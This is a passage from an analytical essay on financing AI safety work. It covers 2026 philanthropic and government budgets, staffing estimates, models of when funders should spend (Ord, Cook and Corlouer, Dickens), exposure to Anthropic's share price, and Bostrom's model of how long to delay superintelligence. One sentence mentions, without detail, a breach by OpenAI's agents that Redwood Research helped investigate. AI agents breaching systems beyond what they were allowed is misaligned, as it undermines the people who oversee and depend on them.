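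Chevalier suggests that the public finds very small risks hard to judge, and that countries hope others will pay. Both problems are probably worse for AI, because nobody can measure the danger the way astronomers measure an orbit, and a country that held back its own AI industry could lose business to one that did not.

### What funders spend in 2026

Much of the money for AI safety outside the AI companies comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

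The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking grants, lists expected figures for other funders, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. Its figures for 2026 total nearly $1.8 billion, compared with about $550 million in 2025. Many are the compiler's best guesses. The Longview figure, for example, comes from doubling the amount for the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice when one funder gives to another.

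Committed money may also be spent over several years, or not at all. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, the alignment non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is firm, and that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two. If grants last three years on average, these funders will probably give researchers well under $1 billion in 2026.

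Government money is steadier but smaller. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million it budgeted for 2025/26. In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress must vote separately to provide the money.

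The leading AI companies employ many safety researchers but do not publish safety budgets that outsiders can compare. Some laboratories give computing credits to outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Credits are useful for experiments, but they work only on the company's service and cannot pay salaries, so they should be counted separately from cash.

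The largest figure in circulation is a projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) attributes it to Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That sum covers every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend partly on those companies' value. A planner should leave this money out of the budget until it arrives.

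Investment in AI itself is far larger. Lashkari estimates it at about 1% of US GDP, or over $300 billion a year at today's GDP. Even the full $1.8 billion of expected commitments is only about $1 for every $170 of that investment.

### How many people the money could employ

The cost of a researcher includes computing, managers and office space as well as salary. According to DSIT's annual report, the AI Security Institute has grown to over 100 technical staff, which works out at up to about £600,000 each, though some of that pays for other staff and for grants to outside researchers. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff. If its firm $108 million supported 60 people for three years, each would cost $600,000 a year. So $600,000 a year per person seems a reasonable rough estimate.

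At that price, 1% of US GDP would pay for about 517,000 people. The field has about 1,800, based on the estimate behind the earlier person-year figures, so it would have to become nearly 290 times larger. That would take 31 years at 20% annual growth, and 14 years even at 50%.

The need to train newcomers is one reason for the limit. If each experienced researcher could bring one newcomer up to full independence every two years, the field could grow by at most about 50% a year, and its best people would lose a good deal of research time to teaching. Higher salaries can attract researchers from other fields, but they still need to learn the subject. Offering more to people who already work in AI safety mostly moves them between employers.

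Funders have limits too. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own staff time. According to the bulletin, 70 people there work on AI safety, so each has to place about $14 million a year. The organisation has responded by making grants faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Moving faster is probably right given how soon the danger may come, but quick decisions on large grants will lead to some expensive mistakes.

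Computing can absorb money much faster than hiring can. Resolution intends to buy a lot of computing, both for AI systems that help with reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments. If each researcher used another $1 million of computing a year, 1% of GDP would still pay for about 194,000 people, more than 100 times as many as work in the field now. The computing could also produce results faster than people could check them, as some scientists already find with AI.

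### A stepped budget

Increasing the budget in steps avoids giving the field more money than it can use. The budget below covers the whole world, including safety staff at AI companies, and starts with 1,800 people. Staff numbers grow by 50% a year for five years and 20% a year for the next five, then stay level. The cost per person rises because each researcher uses more computing. About a third of the staff would work on law, standards and inspection, since decisions take up nearly half of the 27-year programme. All amounts are in today's dollars.

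| Years | Staff at the end | Cost per person | Yearly budget at the end | Total for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4,050 | $0.6 million | $2.4 billion | $4 billion |
| 3–5 | 13,700 | $0.8 million | $11 billion | $23 billion |
| 6–10 | 34,000 | $1 million | $34 billion | $122 billion |
| 11–30 | 34,000 | $1 million | $34 billion | $680 billion |

The thirty years of work would cost about $830 billion, which is less than three years of spending at 1% of US GDP. If 50,000 to 100,000 person-years are enough, as Roger Dearnaley's guess implies, the field would complete that much work between years six and eight.

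If the difficulty is unknown, the return on spending falls sharply over time. In the earlier illustration, each doubling of the total work added 10 percentage points to the chance of success. On that assumption, the first ten years of this budget give a 41% chance of a solution for about $149 billion, or $3.6 billion per percentage point. The next twenty years raise the chance to 64%, at about $30 billion per point. Those later years could still be worth funding, but governments don't need to promise the money now.

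Funders should move to the next step only if organisations have filled their posts without lowering their standards and spent most of the previous year's money, and if researchers are getting better at predicting how new models will behave. If predictions are not improving, a bigger budget for the same methods is unlikely to help, and the money would do more good in other approaches or in policy. A foundation with a fixed fund must also decide what share of it to spend each year.

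The first year would cost about $1.6 billion, some of which AI companies already pay as salaries. Private funders could cover the rest if their 2026 commitments turn into spending at the expected rate. By year five the budget would be $11 billion, which would have to come from governments, a levy on AI companies or a good part of the philanthropy that Berger expects. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips used for AI. If investment in AI stayed at $310 billion a year, a 4% levy on it would raise $12 billion.

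### Objections to the numbers

All these estimates depend on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody has measured. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post based on Jones's model, raised this problem and added that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand.) If 60% of the money lowered the risk and 40% raised it by as much per dollar, the field would reduce risk by only a fifth as much as if all the money lowered it.

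The choice of curve matters even more. The first ten years of the stepped budget cost about half of 1% of one year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, that spending would remove only 0.3% of the removable risk. On the assumption of unknown difficulty, it would give a 41% chance of a solution. These results differ by a factor of more than 100, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the truth.

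A planner can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how effective the money has to be. At $10 million a life, $1 billion is worth spending if it saves 100 Americans on average. With about 340 million Americans, it only has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. For someone who puts that chance at 1%, this means removing 1/34,000 of the risk, which seems fairly achievable for a field that tests the most advanced models and sometimes finds serious faults. A year's spending at 1% of GDP would have to remove about 1/110 of the risk, which is much harder to believe while the field has only 1,800 people.

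A figure like 15.8% also suggests far more precision than the model has. The inputs are round guesses, and the estimated benefits might be ten times too large. But governments still have to decide what to spend, and even a budget of zero rests on a guess about the risk. A range with a break-even point shows the uncertainty better than a single percentage, and a budget that funders review every few years depends less on getting the first guess right.

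Others think the field already has too much money. Lashkari quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the work of AI Impacts and similar groups "a well-funded panic campaign". The field's funding is small compared with the money going into AI development. But commitments for 2026 exceed the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI. They have also roughly tripled in a year, while the number of researchers has grown much more slowly. Some organisations may now have more money than they can use well, even though the field as a whole is far too small for the problem.

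The money is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected commitments in 2026 and is Resolution's only funder so far. If its staff misjudge which approaches are promising, much of the field could make the same mistake. Governments and other foundations could reduce that risk by choosing their own projects instead of adding to Coefficient Giving's grants.

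## Deciding when to spend the money

A foundation with a fixed fund can spend it now or invest it and spend more later. Toby Ord's 2014 essay, the source of the thirty-year planning horizon, discussed the same choice about people's working time.

### Work to do early and work to leave until later

Ord's main argument for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that regulation would have achieved more than research. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway.

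Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, redirecting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them early. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. However, a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart. Ord also counted serial depth, the need to do some steps one after another, as a reason to start early. He was least sure of this reason because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

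| Consideration | Favours | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Waiting | Research on one particular danger |
| Course setting | Starting early | Working out which risks and methods deserve the effort |
| Self-improvement | Starting early | Training, better management, political influence |
| Growth | Starting early | Recruiting, fundraising, investing |
| Serial depth | Starting early | Research whose steps must follow one another |

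Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He still wanted some specialist research early, to find out whether the danger was credible and to give new recruits something concrete to join.

Events have partly supported his view. In his essay for Forethought, he points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, so anyone who spent 2014 making a particular design of AI safe probably picked the wrong design. Ten years ago, he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But this is a selective example, because people tend to overlook the fields that failed.

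Growth also has much less time to produce results. Suppose recruiting does ten times as much good as direct work, but only after ten years. Ord's latest forecast gives a 57% chance of having those ten years, which cuts the advantage to 5.7 times. Daniel Kokotajlo's spring forecast cuts it to 2.6 times. If the chance of having ten years is below 10%, direct work is better.

### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

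In a reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for doing more direct work straight away. If AI came soon, few people would have worked on its safety by then, so each extra person would make more difference. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that, by multiplying three ratios:

(chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (relevance of today's work if AI is early ÷ relevance if it is late) × (total work done if AI is late ÷ total work done if it is early)

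Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, which makes work aimed at early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival. However, this assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. A second model assumes it does, so only the chances and the amount of past work on each problem matter. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work aimed at late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

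Only five people estimated the last ratio in the first model, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30, which is enough to reverse the result. Early arrival also looks more likely relative to later arrival than it did in 2015. Ord's forecast implies roughly a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035 and a 44% chance that it arrives in the following 50 years, a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.22. If the other estimates still held, work aimed at early arrival would now come out ahead in both models, by factors of about 14 and nearly three. They probably don't all hold, since far more people now work on the subject, but the case for leaving direct work until later is much weaker than it was.

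### What a dollar is worth next year

Suppose a fund earns 7% a year after inflation, and the deadline, after which the money can do no good, has a 10% chance of arriving each year. A dollar held for a year is then worth 1.07 × 0.90, or about 96 cents, on average. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the dollar is worth about $1.05. The break-even point is a yearly chance of about 6.5%.

If every dollar bought the same amount of safety, the funder would spend everything at once if above that point and wait if below it. In practice, the last million dollars of a year's spending does less good than the first.

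Suppose instead that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. The best plan is then to spend a share of the fund each year equal to the yearly chance that the deadline arrives. This share doesn't depend on the return on investment. A higher return means that waiting leaves more money to spend, but an extra dollar does less good when the funder is richer, and under this assumption the two effects cancel exactly.

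| Yearly chance that the deadline arrives | Value of $1 held for one year | Value of $1 held for ten years | Best share of the fund to spend each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.05 | $1.61 | 2% |
| 5% | $1.02 | $1.18 | 5% |
| 10% | $0.96 | $0.69 | 10% |
| 15% | $0.91 | $0.39 | 15% |

A donor also has to consider whether the money will still go to good projects later, and whether those projects will achieve as much per dollar. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, includes both factors in *Investing to Give*, alongside the financial return. These two factors can easily determine whether it is better to wait. With a 2% yearly chance that the deadline arrives, a dollar held for a year is worth $1.05. A 2% yearly chance that the trustees lose interest and a 5% yearly fall in what a dollar achieves would reduce that to 98 cents.

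The rule for the best share works only if the yearly chance stays constant. Otherwise, the best share is one divided by the average number of years left. Ord's median forecast is just 12 years away, but his long tail of late dates raises the average to about 50 years. A funder using this formula would therefore spend only 2% a year, which seems too slow. People need to be ready when AI arrives, but the formula lets the benefits of each year's work add up without limit, so it gives great weight to centuries in which AI never arrives.

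### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model built around readiness. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety, divides it between research and influence, and can save whatever is left. Influence means some control over how AI develops, through contacts at AI companies or through policy.

Three equations describe what happens each year. In words, with the main inputs that Cook chose, they are:

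change in money = investment growth − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × a competition factor − 25% of existing influence

The small exponents produce diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more research. Research loses value as AI changes, and influence fades faster, because a company where the funder has friends may fall behind its rivals. The competition factor makes influence more expensive as more groups try to win it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

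Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model averages this chance over the possible arrival dates and searches for the spending plan with the highest average. Success counts for 2% less each year, to allow for other catastrophes and the possibility that somebody else solves the problem.

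The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The article gives more than one figure for two of the cases.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, split about evenly between research and influence. Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time.

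Because of the S-shaped curve, a hard problem calls for either the fastest or the slowest spending, depending on how close AGI is. If there is time, a funder with too little money to reach the steep part of the curve does better to save until it has enough. If AGI is close, saving is pointless, so the funder has to spend heavily and hope that is enough.

The best plan raises the chance of success by about 39% compared with spending 4% every year, if AGI is expected around 2030 and the difficulty is medium. That would turn a 20% chance into about 28%. If the difficulty is high and the median date for AGI is 2050, the gain is less than 2%, so a funder who expects this has little reason to worry about timing.

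### How much the inputs matter

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted spending as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. In November 2022, he tested spending plans on random combinations of values for nearly all the inputs, instead of using one best guess for each. The best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, so these figures are also rough, but they suggest that a rate like 35% makes sense only for someone confident about both the date and the difficulty.

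One of the inputs was out of date within weeks. Cook estimated the wealth of the effective altruism movement, whose donors supplied most of the money for AI safety, at $32.3 billion. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Cook had also assumed that the money was growing by about 20% a year, based on an increase from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's share, the growth rate was about 6%.

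Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, though it stays above 3%. Having less money also favours saving, for the reason given above. Halving the starting funds cuts the model's measure of success from 32% to 22%, a far bigger loss than poor timing causes in most of the cases.

### Dickens's slower schedule

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, reached lower figures in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, the funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be needed, and the probability distributions for both have long tails. If the research falls short when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it is enough, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things.

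If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year in the decades around that date. If the median is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, the rate is 5% a year for the first decade and falls to 1–2% if AGI hasn't come by then.

The models differ most in how they value leftover money. In Dickens's model, money is still useful after a safe AGI arrives, so the funder always has a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success, so unspent money has no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model did the same, and its optimal plan was to spend much faster, in some conditions the entire fund at once. Dickens thought that made the question too easy. But if AGI makes the world enormously rich, a charity's leftover millions may hardly matter, and his earlier draft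 would be closer to the truth.

The models also differ in their assumptions about delay. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder loses little by waiting and then spending a great deal. Cook and Corlouer assume diminishing returns, which make a sudden burst of spending less effective. They also assume that money grows faster to begin with, so their funder can spend 12% a year while the fund still grows.

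Still, the two models' results are fairly close when Cook allows for uncertainty in his inputs, since his 4–6% overlaps with the top of Dickens's range. Dickens also thought that funders concerned with the long-term future were, more likely than not, spending below the best rate at the time.

A reader asked Dickens what would happen if people, rather than money, were the scarce resource. He ran his model for a movement that had 1% of the labour it needed and could grow by 20% a year. In the result, everyone worked on recruiting and training until 2050, and research started only then. This takes Ord's argument for growth to an extreme, and it depends on the movement growing at the same rate for decades without doing any of the research it exists to do.

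### What readers found odd

One reader of Cook and Corlouer's article objected that no single funder controls all the money. Each funder has to guess how the others will respond, and one who expects the others to spend heavily next year may do better to spend now, or to save for something they will neglect. Cook thought it was reasonable to assume a single funder because most funders in the field wanted the same outcome.

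The same reader found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. The model can include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when everyone knows it is coming and funders can spend on last-minute work. The value of that spending seemed to depend on whether the user entered the money in dollars or in millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook replied that the main results did not include the fire alarm.

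Another reader thought that funders would do harm if they lowered their standards far enough to spend so much. Funders might already be supporting every good project they can find, the reader argued, and a movement that wastes money gets a bad reputation. The model assumes an endless supply of projects that get gradually worse but never become harmful. The reader's objection is strong against a sudden jump in spending, but weaker against a gradual increase that gives organisations time to form.

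In a second version of the model, about people's capacity instead of money, the hardest effort came after the year in which AGI was most likely to arrive. One reader wondered whether this showed that the model was wrong. The delay is less strange than it seems, because the most likely year comes early in forecasts with a long tail. Kokotajlo's spring forecast, for example, put most of the probability after its most likely year.

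### How newer forecasts change the advice

Cook and Corlouer used three median dates, which were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. Ord's median of 12 years falls between the first two. A funder who shares his forecast and thinks the problem is of medium difficulty would spend between 12% and 30% a year. Kokotajlo's current forecast is earlier than any date in the table.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, worked out how much a funder gains by changing its spending plan when its forecast changes. He compared a median forecast of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who had been nearly certain of the wrong one could raise the chance of success by about 20% to 40% by switching plans. When the probability of the early forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, adjusting the plan brought almost no gain, so a foundation doesn't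 need to rewrite its budget every time someone revises a forecast by a few months.

The 3% figure is also out of date. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna says that she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", which means giving fast enough that the fund eventually runs out. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from them, is on track to give $2 billion across all its causes this year, more than twice last year's total, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

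### Preparing for both early and late arrival

Since nobody knows the arrival date, a funder can divide the money between work that pays off soon and work that pays off late. In his Forethought essay, Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He is less sure that people who already work on AI safety should do the same, since some of them may already be betting on an early date instead of hedging against one.

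An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a funder has $100 million and sees a 20% chance of early arrival and an 80% chance of late arrival, and each doubling of the total spent on either case adds the same benefit. If nobody else is spending, the best division is $20 million for early arrival and $80 million for late. If others will later add $100 million for late arrival, the funder should put $40 million into early arrival. But if others are also already spending $30 million on early arrival, the funder needs to add only $16 million. The right amount depends heavily on what everybody else is doing, which Ord admits he doesn't fully know.

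Plans for a late arrival also need to be different, because the world will have changed. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make advanced chips of its own. Projects that depend on knowing today's officials would lose much of their value, while research fields, organisations and trained people would keep more. Ord also warns against predictions that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

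He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can stay ahead even after a large discount. The newest forecasts imply a larger one. If there is a 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think, a five-year project keeps at most 65% of its value and possibly less than 35%, so it has to be at least one and a half to three times as good as a quick one. Many doctorates and new institutes won't be that much better, though some will.

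### Saving for a time when AI does the research

The best argument for holding on to money in 2026 is that AI may soon make research much cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much research next year as it does now. With a 7% return and a 10% chance that the deadline arrives first, a dollar held for a year is worth 1.07 × 0.90 × 2, or about $1.93.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, replies to the philosopher William MacAskill's version of this case. It argues that donors should spend while people still have some power over events. It also argues that donations now create more good places to give in one to five years, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to grow. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks it will often be best to spend money now on things that let donors give faster and more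 effectively at the crucial moment.

That seems right, since cheap AI research helps only if somebody can choose the questions and check the answers. A funder could pay for those people and their tools now and keep a reserve for computing. In one of Cook and Corlouer's tests, the ability to spend 10% of the money in the six months after a fire alarm raised the measure of success by 36%, and the best plan also called for faster spending before the alarm. But these results come from the part of the model that the reader criticised, so they deserve little weight.

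### Donations that rise and fall with AI shares

Much of the money donors expect in the next few years is in AI company shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and the price briefly reached $114.99 that day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains how this affects charitable pledges, which *TechCrunch* had valued at about $156 billion with the shares near $95. The total covers a company fund that holds 5% of Anthropic, shares pledged by employees, and the company's matching gifts of up to three shares for each one pledged. At $87.64, the same pledges were worth $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes their value by about $1.6 billion. Between the first day's peak and that close, the pledges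 lost about $45 billion, or 25 times what funders expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. If 5% did and donors spent a tenth of that each year, $144 billion would provide about $0.7 billion a year. How fast donors give matters as much as the share price. Smith and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger discussed the projection of roughly $40 billion a year for all American causes, which is based on about $370 billion of new charitable assets and spending of 10% a year. At 3% a year, it would be about $11 billion.

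The money may also arrive late. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company fund has no timetable for its grants. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledges are not binding, and some of the shares could stay locked up until November 2027. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI may well have overtaken the top experts by a date only weeks later.

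Holding AI shares does give a safety funder a hedge against uncertainty about how fast AI will advance. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise when the money is needed most urgently, and if AI stalls, the funder will have less money but more time. The hedge fails if a company less careful than Anthropic takes the lead, because Anthropic's shares could fall while the danger grows. It also fails if governments slow AI down, because that success for AI safety would reduce the money available for it.

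This creates a conflict of interest for the organisations that depend on the money. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which helped to investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. But as long as a charity holds the shares, its budget depends on their price.

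After FTX collapsed, people who had left their jobs to start safety organisations found that the money they expected was gone. Anthropic is a real business with publicly traded shares, so a total loss is much less likely, but a 40% fall is quite possible. An organisation that hired for a $10 million budget would then have $6 million. Funders can protect such an organisation by selling shares early and promising several years of grants in cash.

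The prospect of new money also affects what existing donors should do. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, considered giving from his savings before Anthropic's employees could sell their shares. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, he expected that good organisations would soon be short of capacity instead of money. In his example, $100,000 would raise an organisation's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year. A commenter on *reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* went further and argued that anything with a clear case for its importance will be able to find funding, and that the scarce resource will be attention for important projects that are hard to judge.

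They may be right about the direction, but the new money isn't certain. Suppose total spending on AI safety is $1.8 billion this year. In three years it will be $5 billion if the new donors appear, and $1 billion if they don't, because today's funders will have spent down. If the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, a dollar saved for the $5 billion case does only 36% as much good as a dollar spent now. With a 30% chance that the new donors never appear, a saved dollar is expected to do 79% as much good, before allowing for investment returns or the chance that the deadline comes first. Most of that value comes from the case in which the new money doesn't arrive, so a reserve is useful mainly if it isn't in AI shares.

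## Gaining more time and what it costs

If research and decisions need more years than remain, and money cannot speed them up enough, the other choice is to delay the technology. A delay gives people longer to make AI safe, but it also postpones any good that AI would do. If AI would cure most diseases, for example, a delay could leave a very large number of people to die or stay ill while they wait for those cures.

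### Bostrom's surgery patient

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the survey behind the thirty-year horizon, weighs the harms of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, though not for too long. The disease stands for ageing and everything else that kills people, about 170,000 of them a day.

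His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

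Bostrom's model includes only the deaths of people now alive as a harm of extinction, not the loss of all later generations. He left future generations for another paper, and told a reader that he would not endorse excluding them all things considered. He also denied that the model makes a 97% risk acceptable, since the model shows only the effect on life expectancy.

People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times Bostrom finds best. In it, a yearly fall of 10% means that a 20% risk becomes 18% after a year.

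| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the best waits are no longer than a few years. If the risk falls quickly, it is soon low enough to launch, and if it falls slowly, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Long waits make sense when the risk is very high. If it starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years, and if it never falls, it is best never to launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a similar view of the danger, so Bostrom's arithmetic supports a very long halt for anyone who shares their estimates, even without counting future generations.

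Bostrom also considers a pause after developers have built AGI but before they put it into general use. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system. In one example, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 5% after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and still leaves a risk of about 10%. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and slow down at the end.

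The advice to hurry to AGI and pause at the end doesn't account for the time governments need to make decisions. Laws and treaties would take just as long, so governments could reach the critical moment with no rules in place. The advice also depends on someone being able to pause, and Bostrom himself estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

### When to stop waiting

A simplified version of the model shows how the waits come about. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 20% a year. After t years it is

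p = 20% × e^(−0.2t)

Let h be the yearly chance of dying from something else in the meantime. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Waiting helps for as long as the risk falls by more than the wait costs. The risk is falling by 0.2p a year. The cost of waiting is h × (1 − p), because only people who would have survived the launch lose anything by dying first. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

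0.2p = h × (1 − p), so p = h ÷ (0.2 + h)

If h is 1%, the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 4.8%, after about 7 years. If h is 0.1%, it should happen when the risk has fallen to 0.5%, after about 18 years.

The 1% figure is the yearly death rate for people now alive, rounded up. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The 0.1% figure stands for the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes human extinction in a given year. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, ordinary deaths do not count against waiting.

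Bostrom cites a closely related rule that Damon Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional growth in the chance of a safe outcome equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

The rule is easier to see in terms of lives, using a world population of about 8.3 billion. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by 3.6 percentage points, which saves about 300 million lives on average, while 83 million people die at a death rate of 1% a year. In the eighth year, the fall in risk saves only about 74 million lives, slightly fewer than the 83 million lost while waiting.

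The waits Bostrom calculates tend to be shorter because he uses a higher death rate. An average of 40 years of remaining life implies a death rate of 2.5% a year, if the rate is constant, and that would cut the 7-year wait to about three years.

### Who counts and how fast safety improves

The next table keeps the starting risk at 20% and varies how quickly it falls. The middle column counts deaths among people now alive, and the last column counts only extinction.

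| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Best wait with a 1% death rate | Best wait with a 0.1% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No wait | 72 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 46 years |
| 10% | 8 years | 30 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 9 years |

The two columns differ most when safety improves slowly. At 2% a year, launching immediately is best for people now alive, but launching in 72 years gives humanity its highest chance of survival. At 50% a year, the two launch dates are only about four years apart. Faster safety research would therefore reduce both the danger and the disagreement about ethics.

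At 20% a year, waiting 18 years instead of 7 raises humanity's chance of survival from about 95% to 98%, but it still lowers the chance that a person alive today lives to see a safe superintelligence, from 89% to 83%.

Age matters for the same reason. Someone of about 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying each year and, on these assumptions, gains nothing by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old whose annual chance of dying stayed at 0.07% would do best to wait about 20 years. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the wait.

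The people who decide when to launch the AI may consider the yearly risk to themselves rather than to humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch the AI when its risk was 4.8%, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity's survival.

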